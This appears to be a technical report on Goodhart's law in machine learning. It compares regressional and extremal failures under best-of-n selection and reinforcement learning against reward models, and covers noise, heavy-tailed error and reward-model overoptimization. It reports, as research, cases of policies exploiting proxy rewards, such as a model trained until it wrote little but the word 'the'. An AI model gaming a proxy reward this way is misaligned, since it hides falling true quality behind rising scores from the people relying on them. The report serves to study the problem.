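# Regressional and extremal Goodhart: where optimized proxies fail and what novelty detectors can flag

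## Proxies, selection and the two kinds of failure

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimize for it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975, writing about monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when a government tries to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by how many papers they publish, which leads some of them to split one paper into three incomplete ones. The problem is very common in machine learning because what designers want is usually hard to measure, so they optimize a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to measure.

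In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same question, a second network scores each one, and the program keeps the highest scorer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested this procedure on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the winning score kept rising. The larger pools contained wrong answers that scored higher than the right ones.

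The wrong answers that scored highly may have been ordinary ones, of the kind the model writes all the time, whose scores happened to be too high. With enough draws, some wrong answer will get a high score by chance. Or they may have been in a style or format that was rare in the scoring network's training data, where its scores are unreliable. The two cases need different fixes, because a filter that rejects unusual answers might catch the second kind but would let the first through.

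A decline like this is probably not the usual outcome, at least for small pools. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 65 combinations of task and scoring network, with 32 answers per question, and found few declines, all in code generation. But a curve that is still rising at 32 answers could still fall by 1,000.

### Scores, errors and best-of-n

Write V for the true value of an answer (whether the sum is right, say) and U for its score on the proxy. The error X is whatever is left over:

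U = V + X

Any score can be split this way, so the substantive assumptions are those about X, especially whether it is equally large for all kinds of answer.

In the mathematics example the proxy is a reward model, a trained network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard recipe. A person or an automatic check compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then fits a number r to each answer, so that the predicted probability of y₁ beating y₂ is

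exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

The comparisons pin down r only for the answers that somebody compared. Everywhere else the score depends on how well the network generalizes.

The base policy is the model that writes the candidate answers, before any selection or further training. Best-of-n, the simplest way to optimize against a reward model, draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest U.

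Researchers usually gauge how hard an optimizer has pushed by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of answers and the old one. It is the average, over the answers that the optimized procedure returns, of the logarithm of (new probability / base probability), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n the calculation is short. Rank the base policy's answers by score and let u be an answer's quantile, so that u = 0.99 means it outscores 99% of what the base policy writes. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u among winners is −1/n, so the average log density comes to

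KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

That is 0.64 nats at n = 4 and about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. OpenAI interprets such numbers by comparison with sampling until an answer falls in a chosen subset, which gives minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. So 5.9 nats is about as selective as sampling until you get a type of answer with a 1-in-370 probability. The value grows slowly with n, and reaching 10 nats would take an n of around 60,000.

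A modest KL divergence can still mean a narrow selection. Gui and colleagues point out that at n = 64, or 3.2 nats, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. A flaw in the reward model that affects only this top 1% could spoil about half of the output while barely changing any average measure of the model's accuracy.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, as is normal for long texts.

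### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a taxonomy of Goodhart failures in December 2017 and restated it in MIRI's *New paper* (2018). In his taxonomy, the lucky answer is a regressional failure and the strange one is an extremal failure.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a proxy selects for the goal and "also for the difference between the proxy and the goal." A point with a large proxy value U probably has a large goal value V, but it probably also has a large difference X, so V is predictably smaller than U. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but the best player was 6′3″ (1.91 m), and a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably not be as good.

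In extremal Goodhart, very high proxy values occur only in unusual circumstances, far from the everyday cases where people saw the proxy and the goal go together. The link between them may no longer hold there. For example, height is a proxy for basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″ (2.72 m), would have struggled to play at all. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

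The seven-footer plays worse than forecast, but a coach who knew only the players' heights would still do well to pick him over a shorter man. Picking the tallest player goes badly wrong with Wadlow, and the coach would have done better to choose someone shorter.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives both cases a simple mathematical form. In regressional Goodhart, X is normally distributed noise. If V is also normal, independent of X and has the same variance, then on average half of the amount by which the selected option's U exceeds the mean is error, but a higher U still means a higher expected V. Auction theorists call this kind of overestimate the winner's curse. The paper describes two ways extremal Goodhart can arise. Someone may have fitted too simple a relation to the ordinary range, such as a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms are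 negligible within that range but large outside it. Or the relation itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

A simple geometric example shows how one kind of failure can turn into the other. If U and V are positively correlated and jointly normal, the point with the highest U in a sample has a higher V on average as the sample grows. With U on the horizontal axis, deleting every point outside a circle around the origin changes little for small samples. But in very large samples, the point with the highest U now lies near the right edge of the circle, where V is zero, no better than the average of a random draw. U and V are still correlated in the bulk of the data, but the boundary now determines which point is selected.

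Garrabrant's taxonomy also includes causal Goodhart, where someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, where another agent games the proxy. Choosing from a fixed pool of answers doesn't have to involve either.

Some readers think that counting regressional failures as Goodhart stretches the law too far. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that if average ability keeps rising with height, even among the tallest players, then height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse a measure at the top. The post grants that the correlation coefficient usually shrinks within a selected group, but that happens whenever one narrows the range. The post would reserve "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error that comes with any imperfect correlation.

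The objection has force because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the relation between goal and proxy, which does not obviously describe the seven-footer. They also concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what was originally discussed. The label is still used, but the dispute shows a useful distinction between a winner that is worth less than its score and one that is worth less than what weaker selection would have found. Only the second is overoptimization, in which stronger selection raises the proxy while true value falls. Independent normal noise makes a shortfall from the score certain but never causes overoptimization.

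The meanings of these terms have also changed. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses "regressional" for a correlation that holds on the training distribution but degrades under optimization pressure, which is close to what Garrabrant meant by "extremal". This report uses both terms as Garrabrant did.

### What "unfamiliar" can mean

Extremal Goodhart depends on the selected option being different from ordinary cases, but people arguing about it tend to conflate several kinds of difference.

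An answer is outside the base policy's support if the policy gives it probability zero, and best-of-n can never return such an answer, however large n is. A language model's network gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) some positive probability, so zeros come from the sampling rule applied afterwards. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truncation Blind Spot* that sampling from only the 50 most likely tokens at each step excluded about 8% of the tokens that human writers had chosen, and sampling from the top 10 excluded about 18%. Changing the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, excludes nothing by itself. The same answer can therefore be inside or outside the support depending on a sampling setting that is unrelated to the reward model.

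The answer may also be inside the support but rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible answers. The base policy gives two of them probability 0.49 each, with true values 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and true value 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest proxy score. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks sound in everyday use. Under best-of-n, the average true value rises from 0.74 for a single draw to 0.84 at n = 4, then falls to 0.47 at n = 100, where the worst answer is selected 87% of the time. The KL divergence from the base policy can never exceed log 50, or 3.9 nats, because selection can at most return the one-in-fifty answer every time.

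Whether a one-in-fifty case counts as unusual depends on where one draws the line. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) notes that if "unusual" means having a density below some threshold, setting the threshold to zero gives back the definition by support. With any higher threshold, a reversible change of coordinates for continuous inputs such as images can alter which points count as low-density, even though the same points stay in the support.

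Being rare also differs from coming from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish between detecting inputs from a different distribution and detecting outliers, which may just be low-density members of the original one. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give an example of the difference. If a standard normal curve is fitted to some data, points from a much narrower normal curve with the same centre get a higher average log density than the original data. Similarly, a language model that collapsed onto one common stock reply would have changed its distribution without producing any unusual answers.

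So far, the comparison has been with the base policy. An answer can also differ from the data used to train the proxy. This sense is closest to Garrabrant's definition, which concerns the worlds where somebody observed the proxy and goal to agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the training comparisons come from one distribution of answers and the optimized policy produces another, so the reward model may have to extrapolate to styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare in its data.

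Novelty relative to the base policy can differ from novelty relative to the reward model's training data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) varied this gap by training reward models on five datasets, in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts came with pairs of answers sampled from the policy about to be optimized. With the 0% dataset, an answer that this policy often produces may be new to the reward model. Conversely, an answer that the base policy would almost never produce may be well represented in the reward model's training data because another model wrote it for the comparisons.

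Some evidence suggests that such mismatches matter in practice. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning, results dropped significantly if the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in the reinforcement learning, or if the reward model was built from a different language model than the policy. The difference in language model had the larger effect, but it is not purely a matter of unfamiliar data, so the finding only partly supports this point. In best-of-16 selection, reward models built from various language models still performed about as well as expected from their benchmark scores.

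A novelty detector is a rule that flags an input for being unlike a reference set, without knowing the input's true value. What it flags depends on the chosen reference set, so a detector built on the base policy's samples will flag different answers from one built on the reward model's training data. Two questions remain. When strong selection on a proxy goes wrong, are the winning answers ordinary candidates, rare ones that the base policy can still produce, or answers from regions where nobody checked the proxy against the goal? And which of those failures could a novelty detector catch?

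## The view that noise among ordinary candidates does the damage

One possible answer is that the winners are ordinary candidates with lucky scores. This view rests on a result from decision analysis. Its main difficulty is explaining why true value would fall, rather than just be lower than the scores predicted.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagined someone choosing among three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is unbiased but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This average disappointment grows to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

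The effect doesn't depend on normal errors or on equal true values. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *a* be the chosen option and *b* the one that is truly best. The estimate for *a* is at least as high as the estimate for *b*, and the true value of *a* is at most that of *b*, so

U_a − V_a ≥ U_b − V_b

The estimates do not affect which option is truly best, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more.

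Expected disappointment is greatest when the three options are equally good, because only noise separates them. Smith and Winkler also spread the true values out to −Δ, 0 and Δ, but their published figures for this case were wrong, which they traced to their simulation in a 2007 correction. The correct expected disappointment is 0.54 at Δ = 1, where the paper had 0.22, and 0.21 at Δ = 2, where it had 0.05. At Δ = 1, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. The disappointment still shrinks as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the paper suggested. The old figures still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

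Only the part of a proxy's error that differs between candidates can change which one is chosen. If a reward model overrates every answer to a hard question by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

### Shrinkage, and why equal noise never reverses the gain

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value. The analyst specifies a prior (a distribution of true values before seeing any estimate) and a noise level for the estimates, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the average true value given the observed estimates. This moves high estimates down towards the prior average, which is why statisticians call it shrinkage.

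The normal case takes a few lines. Let V and X be independent and normal with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X². Look for a constant c that makes V − cU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V with U is σ_V², because X contributes nothing to it, and the variance of U is σ_V² + σ_X². So c is the first divided by the second. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so learning U leaves the average of V − cU at zero. Hence

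E[V | U] = U · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

If value and noise have the same standard deviation, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the value, the expected value is 0.4.

An analyst who reports these adjusted figures is right on average, even about the winner. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues briefly that choosing by the adjusted figures is also at least as good on average as choosing by the unadjusted ones, since it picks the option with the highest expected value given all the estimates. Senn (2008) pointed out that the correction doesn't depend on how many options were compared, which surprises many people. A score of 4 shrinks to 2 whether it was the best of three or of three thousand.

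All of this assumes that the analyst has the right prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that if the prior is wider than the real spread of values, some of the optimism survives. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get these distributions at all.

When every score is equally noisy, shrinkage changes no decision, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, makes this point about the whole phenomenon: the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, and the trouble is an over-optimistic estimate of what they will yield. The formula for best-of-n is just as reassuring. Write m_n for the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 at n = 10, 2.51 at 100, 3.24 at 1,000 and 3.85 at 10,000. The winner's expected true value is

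m_n · σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²)

With both variances equal to 1, that comes to 1.09, 1.77, 2.29 and 2.72. The winner's overestimate grows by the same amounts. More noise slows the rise in true value but cannot reverse it. If noise had no other effect, the view would explain disappointment but not the falling accuracy on GSM8K.

### How unequal noise makes true value fall

Noise alone can also produce the fall in true value that other writers attribute to extremal effects, but only if some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labeled 50, which is exact. The other nine labels are each off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins,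 so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023) works through a larger case, in which a government runs 2,000 trials of health interventions whose quality has a standard deviation of 1. Half the trials have noise of 1 and half have noise of 3, and a reader of the results cannot tell which are which. As the measured result rises from about 2 to 4, the expected quality of the intervention falls, because the result becomes much more likely to have come from a noisy trial. At higher results, expected quality rises again.

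A more lopsided version shows how this affects best-of-n. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1 for every candidate. The noise also has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of candidates, but 5 for the other 1%. The noisier candidates are no better or worse than the rest.

| n | Winner's expected V, raw scores | Share of winners that are noisy candidates | Winner's expected V after shrinking each score by its own noise |
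|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 3% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.45 | 22% | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 84% | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | over 99% | 2.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | over 99% | 3.10 |

The formula for E[V | U] explains the second column. An ordinary candidate's expected value is U/2, and a noisy one's is U/26. At a score of 4, a candidate has about a 90% chance of being ordinary, and its expected value is 1.8. The two kinds are equally likely at a score of about 5. At a score of 7, a candidate is almost certainly noisy, and its expected value is 0.28. A pool of 100 contains one noisy candidate on average, which usually doesn't have the highest score, but a pool of 1,000 contains about ten, and one of them usually does.

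True value reaches a minimum of about 0.42 near n = 3,000. After that, almost all the candidates competing for the top score are noisy, so the equal-noise formula applies and true value slowly rises again. Returning to 1.45 would take about 10¹⁵ draws. For any practical budget, a flaw in 1% of the scores undoes about two thirds of the gain, even if nothing about the flawed candidates looks unusual.

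Shrinking each score according to its own noise level fixes the selection completely. A noisy candidate would need a score of about 60 to match the typical winner in a pool of 1,000, so it effectively never wins. But this requires knowing which scores are noisy. Someone who knows only that 1% of them are noisy can only distrust high scores in general. A candidate's expected value then peaks at 1.83, for a score of about 4.2, and doesn't exceed that again until the score reaches about 48. Picking the candidate nearest 4.2 prevents the collapse but gives up the gains beyond 1.83.

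The recovery at large n depends on the noise level having an upper limit. Neyman also tried drawing each trial's noise level from a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit. Expected quality then fell and never recovered. It was highest, at 0.57 (roughly the 72nd percentile), for a result of about 2.8. A higher result was only a sign that the trial was extremely noisy.

### Heavy-tailed error

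Mixing noise levels with no upper bound produces heavy-tailed error, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results about its effects in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential. They model selection as keeping only candidates with U above a threshold t, then raising t.

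With V and X independent, they proved two results.

- If X is heavy-tailed and V has a tail lighter than X's by a bit more than a factor of t, then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to the plain average E[V] as t grows. (The exact condition on X, called subexponentiality, is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.)
- If X is light-tailed in the sense that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without bound.

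The name "catastrophic" is a little misleading. In the heavy-tailed case, selection ends up achieving nothing, but the result is no worse than a random draw.

Suppose the threshold is 100 and the chance that the error X exceeds x falls as 1/x³. Raising a candidate's true value V from 0 to 1 lowers the error it needs from 100 to 99, which makes passing only about 3% more likely, so passing is almost no evidence about V. If X is instead standard normal and the threshold is 5, the same increase in V makes passing about 110 times more likely, so the candidates that pass are heavily weighted towards high V.

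The proof of the heavy-tailed result splits the values of V into four ranges, using a boundary h that grows slowly with t. Values below −h are improbable before selection and even less probable after it. Between −h and h, the tail of X is so flat that selection barely changes the shape of V's distribution. Between h and t − h, V and X would both have to be fairly large, and with heavy tails it is much more likely that one of them is huge. Above t − h, V would have to make up nearly the whole score, and its tail is too light for that. Nearly all the probability after selection therefore lies between −h and h, so V's distribution is almost the same as before.

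The light-tailed result has a shorter proof. For any level c, a candidate with V below c passes only if X exceeds t − c, while one with V above c + 1 passes whenever X exceeds t − c − 1. The ratio of the first probability to the second goes to zero as t rises, so nearly all surviving candidates have V of at least c. Since c was arbitrary, the average V grows without bound.

Real tasks often cap V, since an answer cannot be better than correct. Gui and colleagues derived the limits for this case as selection gets stronger, again assuming independent error. With normal error, the selected candidate's V approaches the maximum, while with heavy-tailed error it returns to the average. With Laplace error, whose tails decay exactly exponentially, it levels off between the two.

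They also rule out any decline along the way when the logarithm of the error's density is concave. Normal error meets this condition, but the mixture of 99% mild and 1% severe noise doesn't, even though its tails are light and its error is independent of V. Kwa and colleagues write that independence and light tails together prevent overoptimization, but their claim is about the limit. It holds for the mixture, yet true value still falls by two thirds between 100 and 10,000 draws.

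Conversely, heavy tails may do no visible damage for a long time. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, error from Student's t distribution (a bell curve whose tails follow a power law) caused true value to decline clearly within 512 draws when the tails were thick. With much thinner tails, at 30 degrees of freedom, true value kept rising through 512 draws, though in theory it must eventually fall. A flaw in the top fraction δ of scores stays nearly invisible until the number of draws approaches 1/δ.

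Kwa and colleagues ran their own best-of-n simulation up to n = 65,536, with 100 trials at each size. They gave true value, V, a standard deviation of 2 and the error a standard deviation of 1, so most of the ordinary variation in scores came from V. With normal error, V rose throughout. With lognormal or Student's t error, V rose and then started to fall at n of about 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations. In the sixth, it peaked near the end of the range. With Lévy-distributed error, which has infinite variance, V never rose clearly above zero.

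Their theorem does not cover one of the five declines, in which the error was lognormal and V followed a power law. V's tail is eventually the heavier one, so true value should recover at some much larger n. As in the mixture example, the trend over the practical range of n can be the opposite of the trend in the limit.

They also trained a small language model by reinforcement learning on a reward with a deliberate heavy-tailed error, a bonus that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many instances of "the". By the end it wrote little else, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The pattern can therefore arise in training as well as in best-of-n, but they note that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

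Best-of-n may inflate the proxy itself less. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose tails fall off like exp(−x^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1. It bounds the winner's reward by a multiple of (log n)^(1/θ) and concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. This bound on the proxy doesn't ensure that V improves, because independent error with such tails falls under the heavy-tailed theorem whenever V's tail is light enough.

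### Weak and strong forms of the law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the effect of selection depends on the tails. They looked at the correlation between proxy and goal among the top fraction α of candidates by proxy score. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, because further selection is then useless, and strong if it turns negative, because further selection then does harm.

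When the error is normal, the effect is very weak. The correlation among the survivors goes to zero only about as fast as 1/√(log(1/α)), and expected true value never stops rising. When the error is exponential and the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is exactly zero and expected true value is constant past a certain threshold.

Power-law error with the same bounded goal gives the strong form. Expected true value rises, falls sharply and ends where it began. The correlation at the top can get as low as about −1/2 even when the error is tiny overall. They draw a strict rule of thumb from this case. If proxy and goal correlate at 0.9, one shouldn't be more selective than roughly the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

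That rule holds only when the goal is bounded. When both goal and error follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the correlation among the survivors tends to 1, so the proxy becomes excellent at the top. When the error has the thicker tail, the harm can start very late. In one of the paper's examples, it appeared only when selection kept about one candidate in four million.

In their numerical results for lognormal error, true value rose, fell and rose again, but they warned that the computation might be unreliable. The theorem of Gui and colleagues implies that true value must return to its average in the limit in this case, so a second rise could not last.

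*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the weak and strong regimes to the training of general-purpose AI, where the gap is between the objective a developer can measure and the one the developer intends. Work that drops the assumption of independence matters more for the noise view, because without that assumption the tail of the error is no longer a reliable guide.

### Do reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

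Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how fast a tail decays.

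The Pythia scores looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores for the Llama texts, which are closer to what a reward model would score in use. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. A direct search for high-scoring token strings gave no sign of heavy tails.

This is evidence against the heavy-tailed version of the view, at least for these models, but it has two gaps. First, it concerns the score U, since nobody had the true values needed to isolate X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed U strongly suggests a light-tailed X, because otherwise the tails of X and V would have to cancel, and that seems right. The second gap is harder to close, because a sample of 30,000 provides little information about candidates rarer than one in 30,000. If one candidate in 100,000 had very noisy scores, the sample would miss all of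 them about three times out of four, and they would start to win once n reached the hundreds of thousands.

Light tails don't rule out the milder version of the view either, since a light-tailed mixture of noise levels can still cause a decline. If 1% of the scores were severely noisy, they would probably have shown up in these plots as many outliers, but a much smaller fraction would not have.

### What happens without independence

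Every form of the argument so far assumes that the error is independent of the true value, V. Under that assumption, strong selection may do no better on average than a random draw, but it can't do worse. The forum post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* explains why. A candidate with error x passes the threshold t only if V exceeds t − x, and keeping only the higher values of V can't lower their average. This holds for every x. So if the selected answers are reliably worse than the base policy's average, independent noise is not the explanation.

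When the noise level depends on true value, selection can easily do worse than random, even with normal errors. Gui and colleagues proved that if the error is normal and its spread is largest at one particular level of true value, then selection converges on that level. So when the bad candidates are the noisiest, best-of-n systematically picks bad candidates, even though no single error is biased. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the proxy still ranked candidates with an accuracy of 0.83.

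Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for when this happens with questions that have right and wrong answers. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

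n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

This is a rough crossover point, not the exact best n, and it is very sensitive to the difference in spread. With a gap of 1 between the means, a difference of 0.5 between the standard deviations puts n* at about 7, and a difference of 0.25 puts it at about 3,000. Two reward models could therefore look nearly identical on a benchmark but fail at values of n hundreds of times apart.

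Making a proxy more accurate can make selection worse. Kwa and colleagues take a standard normal V with independent normal error of variance 4, where strong selection raises V without limit. They then remove the error for every candidate with V outside the range from −1 to 1. The proxy is now perfect for the best candidates, but a very high score almost always comes from a mediocre candidate with a large error, so V stays bounded. They give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because normal error still favours the mediocre candidates at the top of the range, but either limit supports their point.

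El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which selection drives true value to minus infinity, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value. In their example, the error has slightly thicker tails for worse options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) links error and true value so that the largest errors fall on the options with the least value. In that setting, a lighter-tailed error makes true value fall faster, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. In *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) investigate the causes of such links and distinguish several causal structures, including a hidden common cause, that can make a proxy diverge from its goal.

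Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice", because their results appear to conflict with an earlier finding. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI found that true value falls when one optimizes hard against small reward models, yet the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. They think the most likely explanation is that error and value are linked, with very high-error answers perhaps having features that people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not.

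If that reading is right, the noise view survives in a weaker form. Lucky errors explain why the winner is worth less than its score, and unequal noise can explain a decline. But selection does real harm only when errors tend to accompany low value, and "noise" is a less natural name for such errors. Disappointment alone can't settle the matter, because it can occur without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which outcomes follow a piecewise linear function with no randomness, and an analyst fits a model to evenly spread historical data. The model's best treatment is the most extreme one available, with a large predicted gain. The actual gain is zero, even though the model can be very accurate on average over the data it was fitted to.

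## The view that unfamiliar extremes do the damage

The analyst in that example had no noise, but the fitted model was wrong at the far end of its range, and the search for the highest prediction led there. People who hold the second view think most serious proxy failures work this way. They accept that noise makes the top-scoring option worth less than its score, but they think true value falls mainly when selection reaches options unlike those for which anyone has compared the proxy with the goal.

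### Why regressional error looks benign

Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of his four types, but also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal differ. Someone who faces only regressional error should still pick the option with the highest score. On average, that option will be worth less than its score suggests, but more than any option that scored lower. For extremal error, he advises picking an option with a high score, but not one so high that it comes from a domain very different from the one where the proxy was learned.

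He and Abram Demski, a colleague at MIRI, later related regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Interpolation estimates values between observed cases, so its errors should resemble those already seen. Extrapolation goes beyond the observed cases, where past errors are a poor guide. Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal failures harder to anticipate, because behavior can change sharply and the problem may not appear under weak optimization. They expect regressional effects to appear first and extremal ones only as optimization gets stronger. If so, a proxy that passes every test at n = 10 could fail badly at n = 10,000.

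The Bayesian remedy from the previous section covers both types in principle, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that it would work for extremes in practice. The prior would have to anticipate how unfamiliar options can go wrong, and the optimizer will have picked its option because it looks good under that prior.

The harm from regressional error depends on the noise. In one of their examples, true values are standard normal, and each score is off by +10 or −10 with equal odds. Picking the highest raw score effectively limits the choice to the half of the pool with +10, so the winner of 100 candidates has an average true value of about 2.2, compared with 2.5 without noise. This loss is small and never becomes a decline. But when 1% of the candidates had much noisier scores than the rest, as in the previous section, the top scorer was no longer the best choice. So the claim is right about noise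 that affects all candidates alike, but blaming unfamiliar extremes for a real decline requires showing that uneven noise wasn't the cause.

### Two routes to an extremal failure

In the first of Manheim and Garrabrant's two routes, which they call model insufficiency, the proxy is too simple for the extremes. Suppose the quality of an answer depends on its length L, in hundreds of words, as V = L − L²/20. Someone who has only seen answers of up to 200 words might settle on the simpler rule U = L. At 200 words the rule gives 2 and the true value is 1.8, a difference that is easy to overlook. But true quality peaks at 1,000 words and falls back to zero at 2,000, where the rule gives 20.

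The second route is a change in regime, which they write as

V = U + x if U ≤ a, and V = U + y if U > a

Here the proxy may be exactly right, up to a constant, everywhere anyone has looked. Data from below the threshold a contain no information about y. If y is far below x, true value drops suddenly at the threshold. In this simple form, V then rises with U again, so the damage is a single drop.

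Regime changes can come from the instrument, as with the wind gauge that reads too low in a storm, or from the world. For example, the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up even if every instrument works.

The two routes need different fixes. If the model was too simple, a more flexible one might do better with the same data, although Manheim and Garrabrant warn that the exact relation is often hard to find from a narrow range of observations. After a regime change, only observations from the other side of the threshold can help.

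### The experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The main evidence for this view comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every stage of an optimization run would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They defined its score, the gold reward, as the true value.

They had a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompts and used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs. The label always went to the answer with the higher gold reward, so there were no random labeling errors. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (Two even smaller proxies did little better than chance, and they left these out.)

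They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, separately using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, step by step, towards answers that the proxy scores highly. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

They described the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

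- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the initial policy, and α and β are fitted constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak is at n = 100, the gold reward returns to its starting level only after about five million draws. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

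Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They are less confident about the reinforcement learning formula, which has an infinite slope at the origin and so can't be right for very small d.

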